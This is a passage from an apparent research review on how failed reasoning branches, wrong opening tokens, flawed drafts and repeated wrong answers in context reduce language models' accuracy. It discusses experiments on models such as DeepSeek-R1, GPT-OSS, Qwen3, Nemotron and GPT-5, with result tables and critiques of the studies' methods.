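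*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) shows the effect in real chains. The researchers took wrong chains that Qwen3-4B had written for AIME 2026 problems, cut each at ten evenly spaced points, and had the model continue 16 times from every cut. In the chains they display, success is high from the early cuts, drops sharply at some point, and stays low. Cutting anywhere before the drop helps, whether or not a failed branch caused the drop.

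The drop in the chance of success that Feng and colleagues measured is still real. After the cut, the model has only the text to work from, so if its chance is lower after a branch than before it, the text of the branch lowered it. It is still unclear whether abandoned attempts lower that chance more than other text does in a chain that is heading for a wrong answer.

A direct control would compare each failed branch with an equally long stretch of the same chain that the model did not abandon, measuring the chance of success before and after each. If failed branches do more harm than other reasoning of the same length, the chance of success should drop more across them. Repeating both measurements on chains that reached a correct answer would show whether the harm occurs there too or only in chains that ended in a wrong answer.

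The published numbers allow a crude version of this control. R1's chance of success was 29.4% before the first failed branch, 20.9% after it, 23.8% before the last failed branch and 9.7% after that. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures are 36.4%, 28.1%, 27.3% and 16.5%. All or nearly all of the loss occurs inside failed branches rather than in the text between them, which favours Feng and colleagues' preferred reading. But when a chain has only one failed branch, that branch counts as both first and last, and the apparent recovery between the two comes from counting it twice. The paper does not report how many chains have only one failed branch, and the stretches of text being compared also differ in length.

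No later study seems to have made the equal-length comparison for failed branches, though several from 2026 tested parts of it. *ROM* (2026) cuts chains short when they have stopped being useful and asks for the answer. On Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B, this raised accuracy by 0.3 to 9.5 points. Cuts that kept the same share of the text but ignored its content lowered accuracy, by 4.8 to 15.0 points at a fixed position and by 7.2 to 19.6 at a random one. So removing text does not help in itself. However, these cuts were made to all chains, and the models had to answer immediately, so a cut could stop a chain that was on its way to a right answer. That could not happen in a sample made up only of wrong chains.

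Deleting a branch also shortens the context, which alone can change what a model does. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) tested models that repeatedly chose candidates from a catalogue with a record of earlier failures in the context. Deleting the failures lowered the rate at which models proposed rejected candidates again by an average of 19 percentage points. Replacing the failures with neutral text of about the same length removed much of that benefit, though models differed widely. A Mistral model's rate fell by 31 points with deletion but only 4 with neutral text, so almost all of the effect came from the amount of text. Qwen3-VL-32B's rate still fell by 21 points with neutral text, which suggests that it reacted to the content of the failures. Choosing from a catalogue is very different from competition mathematics, but nobody has checked how much of R1's gain would remain if neutral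 text replaced the deleted branches.

The newest of these studies, *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026), includes the right answers that the editing experiment left out. It used rebus puzzles, in which the arrangement of pictures and characters stands for a word or phrase. The researchers stopped two recent models when their reasoning had run into a conflict, then either kept everything written so far or removed it, leaving the puzzle and a standard note of the evidence and the conflict.

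When Guo and colleagues removed the models' earlier reasoning, the share of cases in which Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong candidate fell from 56.7% to 25.0% of 60 cases. For Qwen 3.8 Max, it fell from 47.7% to 9.1% of 44 cases. The share of right answers rose much less, from 10.0% to 18.3% for Plus (five more puzzles) and from 11.4% to 15.9% for Max (two more). The earlier reasoning clearly made the models more likely to repeat their wrong answers, but when they dropped one, they usually gave another wrong answer. In the same comparison on 22 and 31 cases where the candidate was right, removing the reasoning increased errors. Because Guo and colleagues removed the whole history, including good steps, the result cannot be attributed to failed branches.

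### Wrong beginnings

The opening of a failed attempt can be enough to lower a model's chance of success. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models and Alibaba's QwQ-32B on AIME 2024 problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes did not. The researchers took ten wrong answers from each model, kept the first 15% of the tokens in each answer, and had the same model continue from there 16 times. Pass@1 was nearly 20 points lower than when the models started from scratch. The researchers called this the "prefix dominance trap".

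Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, repeated the test and added right beginnings, using AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond. For each problem they collected four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek's distilled models, kept the first 15% of each, and sampled eight continuations. Wrong beginnings lowered scores by up to 27.5 points (for the 14-billion-parameter model on AIME), and right beginnings raised them by up to 20.2. The researchers call this the "beginning lock-in effect". It was already strong at 15% of the tokens and levelled off at about 35%.

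These experiments also start from answers chosen by their outcome, so some loss after wrong beginnings and some gain after right ones was inevitable, and the finding is the size of the loss. A whole wrong chain lowers the chance of success to zero, and its first 15% can already lower it by 20 or more percentage points. *ParaThinker* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a smaller distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also fell as wrong beginnings lengthened from 100 to 1,600 tokens.

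A bad start makes a model less likely to recover but doesn't rule recovery out. In chains that had originally gone wrong, R1 still reached the right answer in a fifth of continuations after its first failed branch. The explanation in *ParaThinker*, that early tokens "irreversibly commit" a model to a line of thought, is therefore too strong.

Sun and colleagues tried to help the models out by adding "wait" and "however" after the wrong beginning. This won back at most 9.2 points. In Tsui's experiments, "Wait" had removed most of the blind spot for planted errors, although those models had no reasoning training. The kind of mistake probably explains much of the difference. Tsui planted plain errors, such as a false sum, which a model can find by rereading. The poor beginnings that Sun and colleagues illustrate involve rounding off decimals too soon or converting units for no reason. A second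 look at such a beginning need not turn up any false statement. (How models deal with errors inserted into otherwise sound reasoning is a subject of its own.)

*Learning from Peers* also tests a remedy that doesn't remove the wrong beginning. The model works on several attempts at the same problem in parallel. At regular intervals, it summarizes each attempt in at most 256 tokens, and a program passes some of these summaries to the other attempts. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, this narrowed the gap caused by wrong beginnings from 19.9 points to 7.8. With ordinary beginnings, the same model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 64.5% to 77.3% when each attempt received the four summaries least similar to its own. On average, dissimilar summaries helped more than similar ones.

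This result casts some doubt on the idea that failed text has to be removed from a model's context. More than half of the bad beginning's effect disappeared once the model had something else to work from, even though the bad beginning was still there. The result also fits the poor performance of "wait", which prompts the model to reconsider but supplies no alternative. The experiment on the gap used only ten problems per model, so the exact share is uncertain. Another possible remedy is to restart from an earlier point in the chain, which requires knowing where the reasoning went wrong.

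### Early and late failures

Feng and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with the work on wrong beginnings. They found little or no correlation between the depth of the first failed step and accuracy in any model. They took this to mean that the presence and extent of failed attempts matter, but not their timing.

The results clash mostly because the two measures pick up different things. A failed node marks a step that the model abandoned, but a model may never abandon a damaging beginning. If a chain starts with a misreading of the problem and builds on it to the end, Claude may mark no node as failed. Early abandonment can even be a good sign, since a model that drops an idea after a few lines has lost very little.

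Depth in the graph is also a poor measure of when a failure occurred. New attempts branch off from the step they start from, so if a model goes back to the problem statement after 10,000 tokens and tries something hopeless, the failed node is close to the top of the graph even though it comes late in the text. The lack of correlation is therefore little evidence about whether early failures hurt more than late ones.

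The edits are better evidence about timing. They show that the last failed branch lowered the success rate more than the first did, by 14.0 points against 8.5 for R1 and by 10.8 against 8.4 for GPT-OSS-120B. That comparison is also biased, because when a chain ends in a wrong answer, its last failed branch is one the model never recovered from. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) finds a similar pattern without editing the chains. Isolated backtracking early in a chain is often compatible with a right answer, while late, clustered backtracking is associated with wrong ones. However, a model already struggling with a problem would produce such clusters whether or not they reduced its chance of success further.

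This objection doesn't apply to the evidence from Bachmann and colleagues, who measured the potential along chains that ended in correct answers, using AIME 2024 problems that each model solved only some of the time. The potential has to rise on average in such chains, so selecting them makes harm harder to find. Bachmann and colleagues still found sharp drops, which they call reasoning tangents.

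| Model | Trained to reason at length | Right chains with a sharp drop | Right chains that rise steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 9.5% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 33% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 40% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 18% | 36% |

Bachmann and colleagues say that tangents are more common in reasoning models. This is true within the Qwen family, but the two Llama models have about as many tangents as Qwen3-0.6B and more than Qwen3-32B.

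In one of their examples, a tangent lowered the chance of success without containing a false statement. Qwen2.5-7B had to find an optimal box and had set the problem up correctly. It then tried a standard inequality between averages, which is valid but gives too weak a bound here, and the chance of success dropped sharply. In this run the model moved on, concluded that two sides had to be equal, found the root of a cubic equation, and got the answer. Most continuations from the end of the tangent did not go as well.

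The percentages in the table count all drops in the chance of success beyond a certain sharpness, regardless of what the text says at that point. The link between these drops and dead ends comes from reading individual chains, mainly from Qwen2.5, which is not a reasoning model but writes chains short enough to follow. Still, this is the best evidence so far that an unproductive attempt itself lowers the chance of success, and that a model can recover from it.

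Good text has an equally strong pull. When Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the first 20% of a chain by the much larger Qwen3-32B, it began to solve AIME 2025 problems that it had never solved alone. Openings from GPT-OSS-20B, a model with a very different style, helped as well. A model builds on whatever reasoning it finds in its context, including reasoning that it did not write. (Later experiments used this to place whole wrong solutions in the prompt.)

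Some of the harm attributed to abandoned attempts may come from errors that the model never abandons. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on logic grids, the game of making 24 from given numbers, and planning tasks. In these puzzles, a program can check at any point whether a correct solution is still reachable. The researchers could therefore tell whether the model was right to drop a line of reasoning or dropped one that might have succeeded. The failed-step fraction does not distinguish between these cases.

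In comparisons of chains of the same length on the same kind of puzzle, dropping a branch that could still have succeeded had an odds ratio of 1.07 for a wrong ending, where 1 means no link. It still wasted tokens, since the model typically spent about a fifth of the chain's tokens elsewhere before it came back to the branch. The odds ratio was 2.90 for deriving something that the established results did not permit, and 10.12 for committing to an answer that contradicted the model's own results or the puzzle. The model's own checks seldom caught an unsupported step.

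The first of these ratios is the least certain. Experts confirmed only 32% of the steps that the method had flagged as premature abandonment or a related fault, and mistaken labels pull an odds ratio towards 1. It is also easier to leave a branch cleanly in a puzzle with a few clear rules than in an open-ended proof.

Li and colleagues also counted the times Qwen3-8B rejected a hypothesis and later derived something from it anyway, which is about the most direct failure to discard that can be observed in text. In these puzzles, chains where this happened were less likely than comparable chains to end in a wrong answer (odds ratio 0.66), but more likely to hit the token limit before reaching an answer (odds ratio 1.42).

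## What happens when a model is shown a failed solution and asked to try again?

A draft is easier to study than a failed branch because the experimenter can put it in the prompt. In early 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Princeton gave 11 models wrong drafts on eight tasks and compared the results with attempts made without a draft.

### Accuracy after a wrong draft

Four of the tasks are competition mathematics, taken from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME and the HMMT (a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students). The others are GPQA-Diamond, the general-knowledge questions of MMLU-Redux, the Game of 24, and CRUXEval-I, a code test in which the model must find an input that makes a short program return a given output. Keeping only problems of medium difficulty left between 10 problems (AIME 2024) and 653 (Game of 24) per task.

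The drafts for each task came from the three open-weight models that scored highest on it. Cheng and colleagues removed the chains of thought, so the tested models received only the written-up solutions. Some models occasionally received their own failed drafts, but GPT-5, the Gemini models and GPT-OSS-20B received only drafts by other models. Cheng and colleagues prompted each model to check the draft step by step, stop at the first fatal error, declare the draft correct or incorrect, and then write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas from the draft. Each model answered every problem 16 times in each condition.

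The table shows the percentage of correct answers when a model starts with no draft, one wrong draft, or two wrong drafts. Nemotron-32B is a reasoning model from Nvidia. Cheng and colleagues tested the closed models only on mathematics.

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 / 81.7 / 82.7 | 76.6 / 77.7 / 76.6 | 91.1 / 84.8 / 85.7 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 / 90.4 / 92.3 | 90.6 / 87.5 / 91.4 | 99.4 / 99.4 / 98.2 | – |
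| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 / 55.3 / 40.4 | 48.8 / 39.8 / 45.3 | 61.0 / 48.5 / 49.1 | 58.2 / 35.7 / 31.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 / 18.8 / 20.7 | 40.2 / 13.3 / 18.0 | 58.6 / 20.5 / 24.7 | 47.0 / 16.9 / 13.2 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 / 61.5 / 51.0 | 61.7 / 52.0 / 50.8 | 80.4 / 65.5 / 64.6 | 66.8 / 49.4 / 37.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 / 31.3 / 31.3 | 39.1 / 35.5 / 40.2 | 49.7 / 36.9 / 41.4 | 57.6 / 34.2 / 23.3 |
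| Qwen3-8B | 45.7 / 20.2 / 11.1 | 21.9 / 22.3 / 27.0 | 42.3 / 34.2 / 32.7 | 47.8 / 27.1 / 20.5 |

The drop in performance varies more than the 10–20% that Cheng and colleagues give in their summary. One wrong draft lowered the average score of the eight open-weight models by about 8 points on HMMT 2024, 13 on HMMT 2025, and 30 on both MMLU-Redux and the Game of 24. A second wrong draft usually lowered scores further on the knowledge questions but often made little difference on the HMMT problems.

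Accuracy sometimes rose. On HMMT 2024, Qwen3-8B did slightly better with a wrong draft than without one, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output improved from 5.1% to 7.4% with one draft and 9.8% with two. These models rarely solved the problems without a draft, so their accuracy could not fall much. The drafts also came from stronger models, and a stronger model's wrong solution may contain steps that a weaker model would not have found.

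More attempts make up for a wrong draft in some models but not in others. With five attempts at each HMMT 2025 problem, GPT-OSS-20B solved 86.0% of the problems at least once from clean starts and 53.0% after a wrong draft. A wrong draft also lowered the 7-billion-parameter Nemotron's single-attempt score on AIME 2025 by 15 points, but with five attempts the model solved 86.5% of the problems with the draft and 87.5% without it.

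### How much of the fall comes from the draft?

The clean-start prompt contains only the problem, while the other adds a draft and asks the model to check it and give a verdict. Cheng and colleagues ran the experiment again without the request to check. Averaged over the four maths sets, GPT-OSS-20B lost 33 points when it had to check the draft and 11 when it did not, so about two thirds of the largest fall in the study depends on that instruction. On AIME 2025, the model scored 46.6% without the checking instruction, compared with 51.9% from a clean start.

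Other models reacted differently. Removing the instruction barely affected Nemotron-32B's score on HMMT 2025 and lowered its score on GPQA-Diamond from 49.4% to 39.4%. The layout of the prompt also matters. When Cheng and colleagues moved the problem to the beginning of the prompt and put the draft in the middle of the instructions, Nemotron-32B's HMMT 2025 score rose by 8 points, but GPT-OSS-120B's score on the code test fell from 81.0% to 55.5%. With or without the instruction, and in either layout, the models in these comparisons nearly always did worse than when they started without a draft. But a figure such as "38 points lost" is specific to the model and the prompt, and could have been very different with another wording.

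A draft also makes the context longer. Cheng and colleagues have no condition with neutral text of the same length, but *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) includes one in a different setting. The researchers had Qwen3-8B carry out household tasks in a text-based game, and at a chosen point they added one to three failed actions, with their error messages, to the record of what the model had done. In a parallel run, they instead added harmless turns, matched in number and token count. The state of the game and the number of actions left were the same in both runs.

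Three failed actions lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 points, and three harmless turns lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9, so the failures accounted for only about a third of the loss. Across all the comparisons, failures lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. A rejected action in a game is much less likely to mislead a model than a worked solution to a maths problem, so these numbers don't apply to drafts, but they show that added text of any kind can cause part of the harm. The length of a draft probably can't explain most of Cheng and colleagues' result, since correct drafts also lengthen the context and generally raised accuracy by a lot. However, a correct draft also supplies the answer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

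### Are the strongest models immune?

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost far less than the open-weight models, and whether they lost anything depends on the margin of error. Cheng and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals only for the open-weight models, and these are implausibly narrow. For GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, the interval is ±0.02 points, or less than two answers out of 9,104, but about one point would be normal for a sample of that size. For GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT 2025, the intervals are below one point, but four or five would be more realistic. A fall of 38 points is far outside both the reported and the realistic margins.

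GPT-5's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 87.5% to 81.7%, or from 182 right answers out of 208 to 170. If we treat the answers as independent, the margin of error on that difference is about seven points, so chance could explain it. Over all four maths sets, GPT-5 gave 826 right answers out of 960 from clean starts and 795 after one wrong draft. That fall of 3.2 points is about as large as its margin of error. A small effect is likely, but the evidence for it is not firm.

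The Gemini results need more caution. Six of the twelve scores for Gemini 3 Pro are identical to those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, including all three on AIME 2025, which may be a copying mistake. Gemini 3 Pro also stayed at 99.4% on HMMT 2025, but the problems were far too easy for it. Cheng and colleagues chose them because the open-weight models sometimes failed on them, and Gemini 3 Pro got 334 of 336 answers right from a clean start.

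The drafts also came from weaker models. In Tsui's experiments, models caught planted errors much more often than errors they had made themselves and failed to correct. A strong model may likewise dismiss a weaker model's draft easily but still be misled by its own. Testing this would require giving Gemini 3 Pro its own failed solutions to problems it solves about half the time.

### Does the new solution resemble the draft?

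A model could do worse after a wrong draft simply because the draft distracts it, not because it drifts towards similar errors. Cheng and colleagues tested for this drift with the Game of 24, in which a player uses each of four given numbers once to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing.

Every solution to this puzzle can be drawn as a tree. The numbers are at the tips, each operation joins two branches, and the last operation is at the root. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other, where each edit inserts, deletes, or relabels a node.

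Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8, and a wrong draft proposes ((8 + 8) + 7) − 4. Here are two possible new attempts, with their distances from the draft if every edit counts as one:

| Expression | Value | Distance from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| ((8 + 8) + 7) − 4 (the draft) | 19 | 0 |
| ((8 + 8) + 4) − 7 | 13 | 2 |
| (7 − 8/8) × 4 | 24 | 5 |

The first new attempt keeps the draft's shape and all its operations. It only swaps the 7 and the 4, which takes two relabellings. Reaching the correct solution requires changing all three operations and moving the 7 to the other side of the two 8s. That move takes a deletion and an insertion because the order of the branches matters.

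For each puzzle, Cheng and colleagues measured how far the answers models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were from that draft. As a baseline, they made the same measurement for answers written without seeing the draft. In all the models they analysed, the answers written after seeing the draft were closer to it. This remained true when the researchers deleted the sentence inviting the model to reuse sound ideas. When the prompt contained two drafts, they measured the distance to the nearer one and found the same pattern.

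This is good evidence that the draft makes the new answer more like it, but weaker evidence that this influence causes the errors. A correct solution can be one edit away from a failed one, so a short distance doesn't mean the answer is wrong. The averages also combine right and wrong answers. If wrong answers to a puzzle tend to look alike, anything that makes a model fail more often will bring its answers closer to a wrong draft, even if the model copies nothing. Comparing only the wrong answers from both conditions would remove this problem.

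Cheng and colleagues also say that the draft distorts the model's "internal reasoning structure", but they built the trees from the expressions the models proposed, which don't show how the models arrived at them. We also can't infer from the Game of 24 how similar a new proof or program would be to a failed one, because solutions to most problems can't be compared as precisely.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measures the pull more directly, in small models that act by calling tools. It compares the probability the model gives to each possible next call before and after seeing one fail, rather than comparing finished answers. The failed call was never the model's most likely choice beforehand, but in a large share of cases it was afterwards. The correct call also became more likely, but by less. Because the two calls usually differ by a single name or value, seeing the failure moved the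 model towards the right area, but more towards the wrong call within it.

### Several rounds of revision

If one failed draft lowers accuracy, a system that keeps revising its own work could get steadily worse. Cheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-20B. The model first answered from a clean start, and each answer, right or wrong, became the draft for the next round. They ran this 16 times and averaged the results. Accuracy declined gradually from round to round, while a majority vote over independent clean starts kept improving as they added answers.

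Accuracy can fall even when a model repairs some wrong drafts in every round, if it spoils more right answers than it repairs. Research on self-correction measures these two effects as recovery and harm rates. On HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-20B started with 58.6% right answers and solved 20.5% of the problems after being shown a wrong draft. If it repaired its own wrong answers at the same rate, the first revision would fix 0.414 × 20.5%, or about 8.5% of all answers. Spoiling just 14.5% of its right answers (0.085 / 0.586) would cancel that gain. The real threshold is probably lower, because a model's wrong answers come mostly from the harder problems, where repairs are rarer.

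GPT-OSS-20B had the most severe contextual drag in mathematics, and the checking instruction harmed it more than any other model. Its decline therefore shows what can happen when a susceptible model is given this sort of prompt, but it doesn't imply that Nemotron-32B or GPT-5 would also get worse.

Systems that show a model several earlier drafts at once have a related weakness. Cheng and colleagues gave models one to four drafts, mixing correct and incorrect ones. Correct drafts generally helped a lot, but when incorrect drafts outnumbered them, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-32B still had trouble on the code test and GPQA-Diamond.

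### The same mistake repeated in a conversation

The prompts in these experiments asked the model to look for errors and did not present the draft as correct. In ordinary conversations, mistakes often pass without comment. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with ten models and ten tasks. In one version, the user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. In the other, the user has already asked the question and received a wrong answer from the assistant, one or more times, and asks it again. Except in the coding tasks, the wrong answer comes with no reasoning to check.

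One experiment tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 problems about shapes, with 50 answers to each problem. The wrong answer shown to each model was its own most common one, or a random number if it never got the problem wrong.

| Model | No mistake (% right) | Two wrong replies by the assistant | Wrong suggestion by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
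| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |

Nam and colleagues report average drops of 37% and 39% for the two kinds of mistake, relative to each model's original score. In percentage points, the average losses are about 20 and 22, but the losses differed greatly between the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 5 points after the assistant's wrong replies but 16 after the user's suggestion, so it may have been deferring to the user more than following earlier text. Gemini was limited to 2,048 thinking tokens, far fewer than reasoning models often use on a hard problem.

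To see what repetition does, Nam and colleagues gave three small open-weight models a wrong option one to five times on six multiple-choice tests. The averages fell with every step:

| Wrong replies in the conversation | Qwen2.5-3B (% right) | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0 | 41.2 | 65.1 |
| 1 | 48.1 | 24.2 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 44.5 | 21.8 | 55.4 |
| 3 | 41.4 | 18.8 | 52.3 |
| 5 | 37.8 | 15.7 | 49.3 |

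The first mistake lowered accuracy the most, and each further repetition lowered it by a few more points. The size of the drop also depended on the test. After five wrong replies, Qwen3-4B's score fell only from 97.0% to 95.2% on school science questions, but from 40.9% to 15.2% on GPQA-Diamond.

Most of the new errors repeated the planted wrong answer. Each GPQA-Diamond question has three wrong options, so about a third of wrong answers would match the planted one by chance. Across seven small models, the share that matched was 45% to 87% after two wrong replies and 75% to 99% after ten. The experimenters had picked the planted option at random, so the model often would not have made that mistake unprompted.

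None of these seven models is a reasoning model, and two of the six tests in the table limited answers to 8 or 16 tokens, too few to reconsider anything. Also, when the assistant gives the same answer five times and nobody objects, the answer appears to have been accepted. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can abandon an attempt it knows has failed, but they do show how strongly earlier text can influence a model when nothing counteracts it.

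This influence does not depend on the earlier text being wrong. In one coding test, Nam and colleagues supplied a correct but clumsy solution to a problem about rearranging three letters, using a table that listed the answer for every possible arrangement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used such a table in 50 attempts before seeing this solution, but used one in all 50 after seeing it five times in the conversation. GPT-4.1 did so once and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. When a user suggested the same solution, GPT-4.1 also adopted it every time. Models therefore differ in how easily earlier text influences them and in whose text has that effect.

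### When the failure carries information

A failed attempt can be worth keeping if it includes facts the model could not have worked out alone. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini repair real bugs in Python programs, with at most eight responses per attempt. They collected 181 failed attempts and had the model retry each one from the original code, once with only the original task and once with a shortened transcript of the failure that included the test output.

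The model fixed 29.8% of the bugs without the transcript and 39.2% with it. The difference is not statistically significant, and Ye and colleagues don't claim a benefit. For all four kinds of record they tried, the confidence intervals rule out a loss of more than about two percentage points on the tests for the bug itself. The apparent gain is smaller on the full test suites, because retries that fixed the bug after seeing earlier test output more often broke something else.

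Contextual drag may still have occurred here, with the test output making up for it. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the transcript contains both the failed attempt and the evidence of what went wrong. A system that runs code can get such evidence easily. On a competition problem with no way to test the answer, the model has only the failed solution and, at most, a statement that it is wrong.

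GPT-5.4-mini dates from March 2026. No study seems to have repeated the wrong-draft experiment on models released since July 2026, so it is unknown whether the small losses seen in GPT-5 have disappeared in its successors or would return on problems that are hard for them.

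## Does knowing that an attempt is wrong free the model from it?

A wrong draft could lower a model's accuracy in two ways. The model may build on an error it fails to notice, which better checking would fix. Or it may reject the draft but still tend towards the same mistake, in which case better checking would not be enough. "Noticing" here means only that the model states, in its reasoning or when asked, that the attempt is wrong.

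Accuracy after a wrong draft depends on both:

accuracy with the draft = n × a + (1 − n) × b

Here *n* is the share of runs in which the model notices the error, *a* is its accuracy in those runs, and *b* is its accuracy in the others. A model that accepts a wrong draft usually repeats the draft's answer, so *b* is close to zero. If a wrong draft reduced accuracy only when the model failed to notice the error, *a* would equal the model's accuracy from a clean start. If *a* is lower, the draft reduces accuracy even when the model notices the error.

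### Recognising bad reasoning and recovering from it

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the two abilities separately. They took five of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and 2,064 questions in science, mathematics and coding. They paired the questions with four kinds of unhelpful reasoning:

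- Uninformative text is filler, such as "Let me break this down step by step", that never mentions the problem.
- Irrelevant text solves a completely different question.
- Misdirecting text solves a slightly altered question. If the model has to evaluate (1 + 2i)6 − 3i, the text may evaluate (2 + 3i)6 − 3i.
- Incorrect text addresses the right question but reaches a wrong answer. A small, error-prone model wrote these attempts.

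To test recognition, the researchers showed a model the question and the text together and asked for a yes or no. The wording depended on the kind of text; for irrelevant text, for example, they asked whether it solved the given question or a different one. The larger models recognised irrelevant text almost perfectly. Misdirecting text was harder to recognise, and incorrect text the hardest. Accuracy generally rose with model size. In 89% of its errors on full-length irrelevant text, the 7-billion-parameter model had started solving the question instead of classifying the text.

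All five models did much worse at recognising incorrect solutions than at solving the same questions from scratch. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that judging a line of reasoning is harder for these models than producing one. The test exaggerates the difference, though, because the models were told not to solve the question themselves, which is the most obvious way to check an answer. The models also tended to approve solutions, accepting correct ones far more reliably than they rejected incorrect ones.

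For the recovery test, the researchers placed the same texts at the start of the model's own chain of thought and let it continue. Without these texts, every model averaged above 70% accuracy. All four kinds of text lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of the model's original score. Irrelevant text, incorrect text and full-length misdirecting text were the most harmful. Full-length texts end with a finished answer, so a model that continues from there has little left to do except repeat it.

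The model recognises irrelevant text when asked, but the recovery test didn't ask it to judge anything, so its failures there may show only that it didn't notice the text was irrelevant. Yang and colleagues read 60 of the 70-billion-parameter model's chains, 30 successes and 30 failures, in which the reasoning began with the first tenth of an irrelevant chain. In 28 of the failures, the model never returned to its own question. It reconsidered its work at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but only to check a step within the wrong problem. In the successes, it realised during its reasoning that it was on the wrong question in 16 cases, returned to the right one while writing its final response in 9, and apparently guessed correctly in 5. With this kind of text, then, the model failed almost always because it didn't notice the mistake.

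Larger models did worse when their reasoning began with a short piece of irrelevant text. The smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, although the larger models were better at recognising such text. Yang and colleagues point out that these short pieces often only restate the other question and outline a plan for it. They found similar patterns in two other families of reasoning models, s1.1 and LG's EXAONE Deep. The small models' advantage shrank as the irrelevant text got longer. Larger models seem more likely to continue the reasoning they are given, but the experiment doesn't explain why, and its largest model is small by current standards.

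Only some ways of prompting the models to reconsider helped. A general instruction in the question to watch for mistakes in earlier thoughts changed accuracy by −5 to +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" directly after the unhelpful text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting text, and by 2 to 13 points for the other kinds. For the first two kinds, accuracy still reached at most about half of what the models scored without any unhelpful text. The added sentence doesn't indicate that there is an error, so a model can reconsider and still accept the error.

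### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

Telling a model that an attempt is wrong removes the need for it to notice this itself. Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiment with one wrong draft, but this time they told the model six times, in capitals, that the draft or its answer was incorrect. They also told it not to copy the answer. As before, they asked it to look for the fatal mistake and allowed it to reuse sound ideas.

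The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over the four sets of competition mathematics, with each set counted equally.

| Model | Clean start | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1 | 61.6 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron-7B | 61.9 | 48.9 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1 | 36.2 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 26.8 | 33.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 46.8 | 31.3 |
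| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7 | 17.5 | 18.9 |

Labeling the draft as wrong recovered about 45% to 65% of the loss for the Nemotron and Qwen3 models. Roughly half the loss on these problems came from the model not being told that the draft was wrong, and the rest remained even when it was told repeatedly.

The GPT-OSS models do not fit this pattern. The label hardly helped GPT-OSS-20B, and it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by another 15 points, too large a drop to attribute to chance. The instruction to inspect the draft may be the cause, since it also accounted for most of GPT-OSS-20B's loss when the draft had no label. With neither the instruction nor a label, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 53.0. Both models did far better when they were not asked to inspect the draft than when they were asked to inspect one they had been told was wrong. The study did not test the label without the instruction, so it doesn't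 show whether knowing about the error helps these models.

Labelling the draft as wrong worked better outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, the label raised Nemotron-32B's score from 49.4% to 64.9%, close to its clean-start score of 66.8%. On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. Nemotron-32B scored 80.3% with the labelled draft and 67.2% from a clean start.

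Cheng and colleagues suggest that MMLU-Redux depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. A simpler explanation is that both tests are multiple choice with four options, so labeling the draft's answer wrong leaves only three. The eliminated option is also tempting, because another model chose it. Accuracy from a clean start is therefore too low a baseline for these tests, and the draft may still be hurting a model that only matches that baseline.

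In the Game of 24, labeling the draft as wrong raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 41.6% to 74.4%, only about four points below its accuracy without a draft. But the draft still influenced what the models wrote. Even with the label, their new expressions were closer to the rejected draft than expressions written without seeing it.

### Knowing where the error is

Telling a model what is wrong with an attempt seems to help more than only labeling the attempt wrong. *MMErroR* (2026), a test of models that read images as well as text, compared several levels of detail on 200 examples. Showing a model the faulty reasoning barely changed its accuracy compared with showing it the question alone. Marking the faulty step helped a little, and naming the type of error helped most. But the type of error is also a hint about how to solve the problem, so part of that gain would probably appear even if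 the model had never seen the faulty reasoning.

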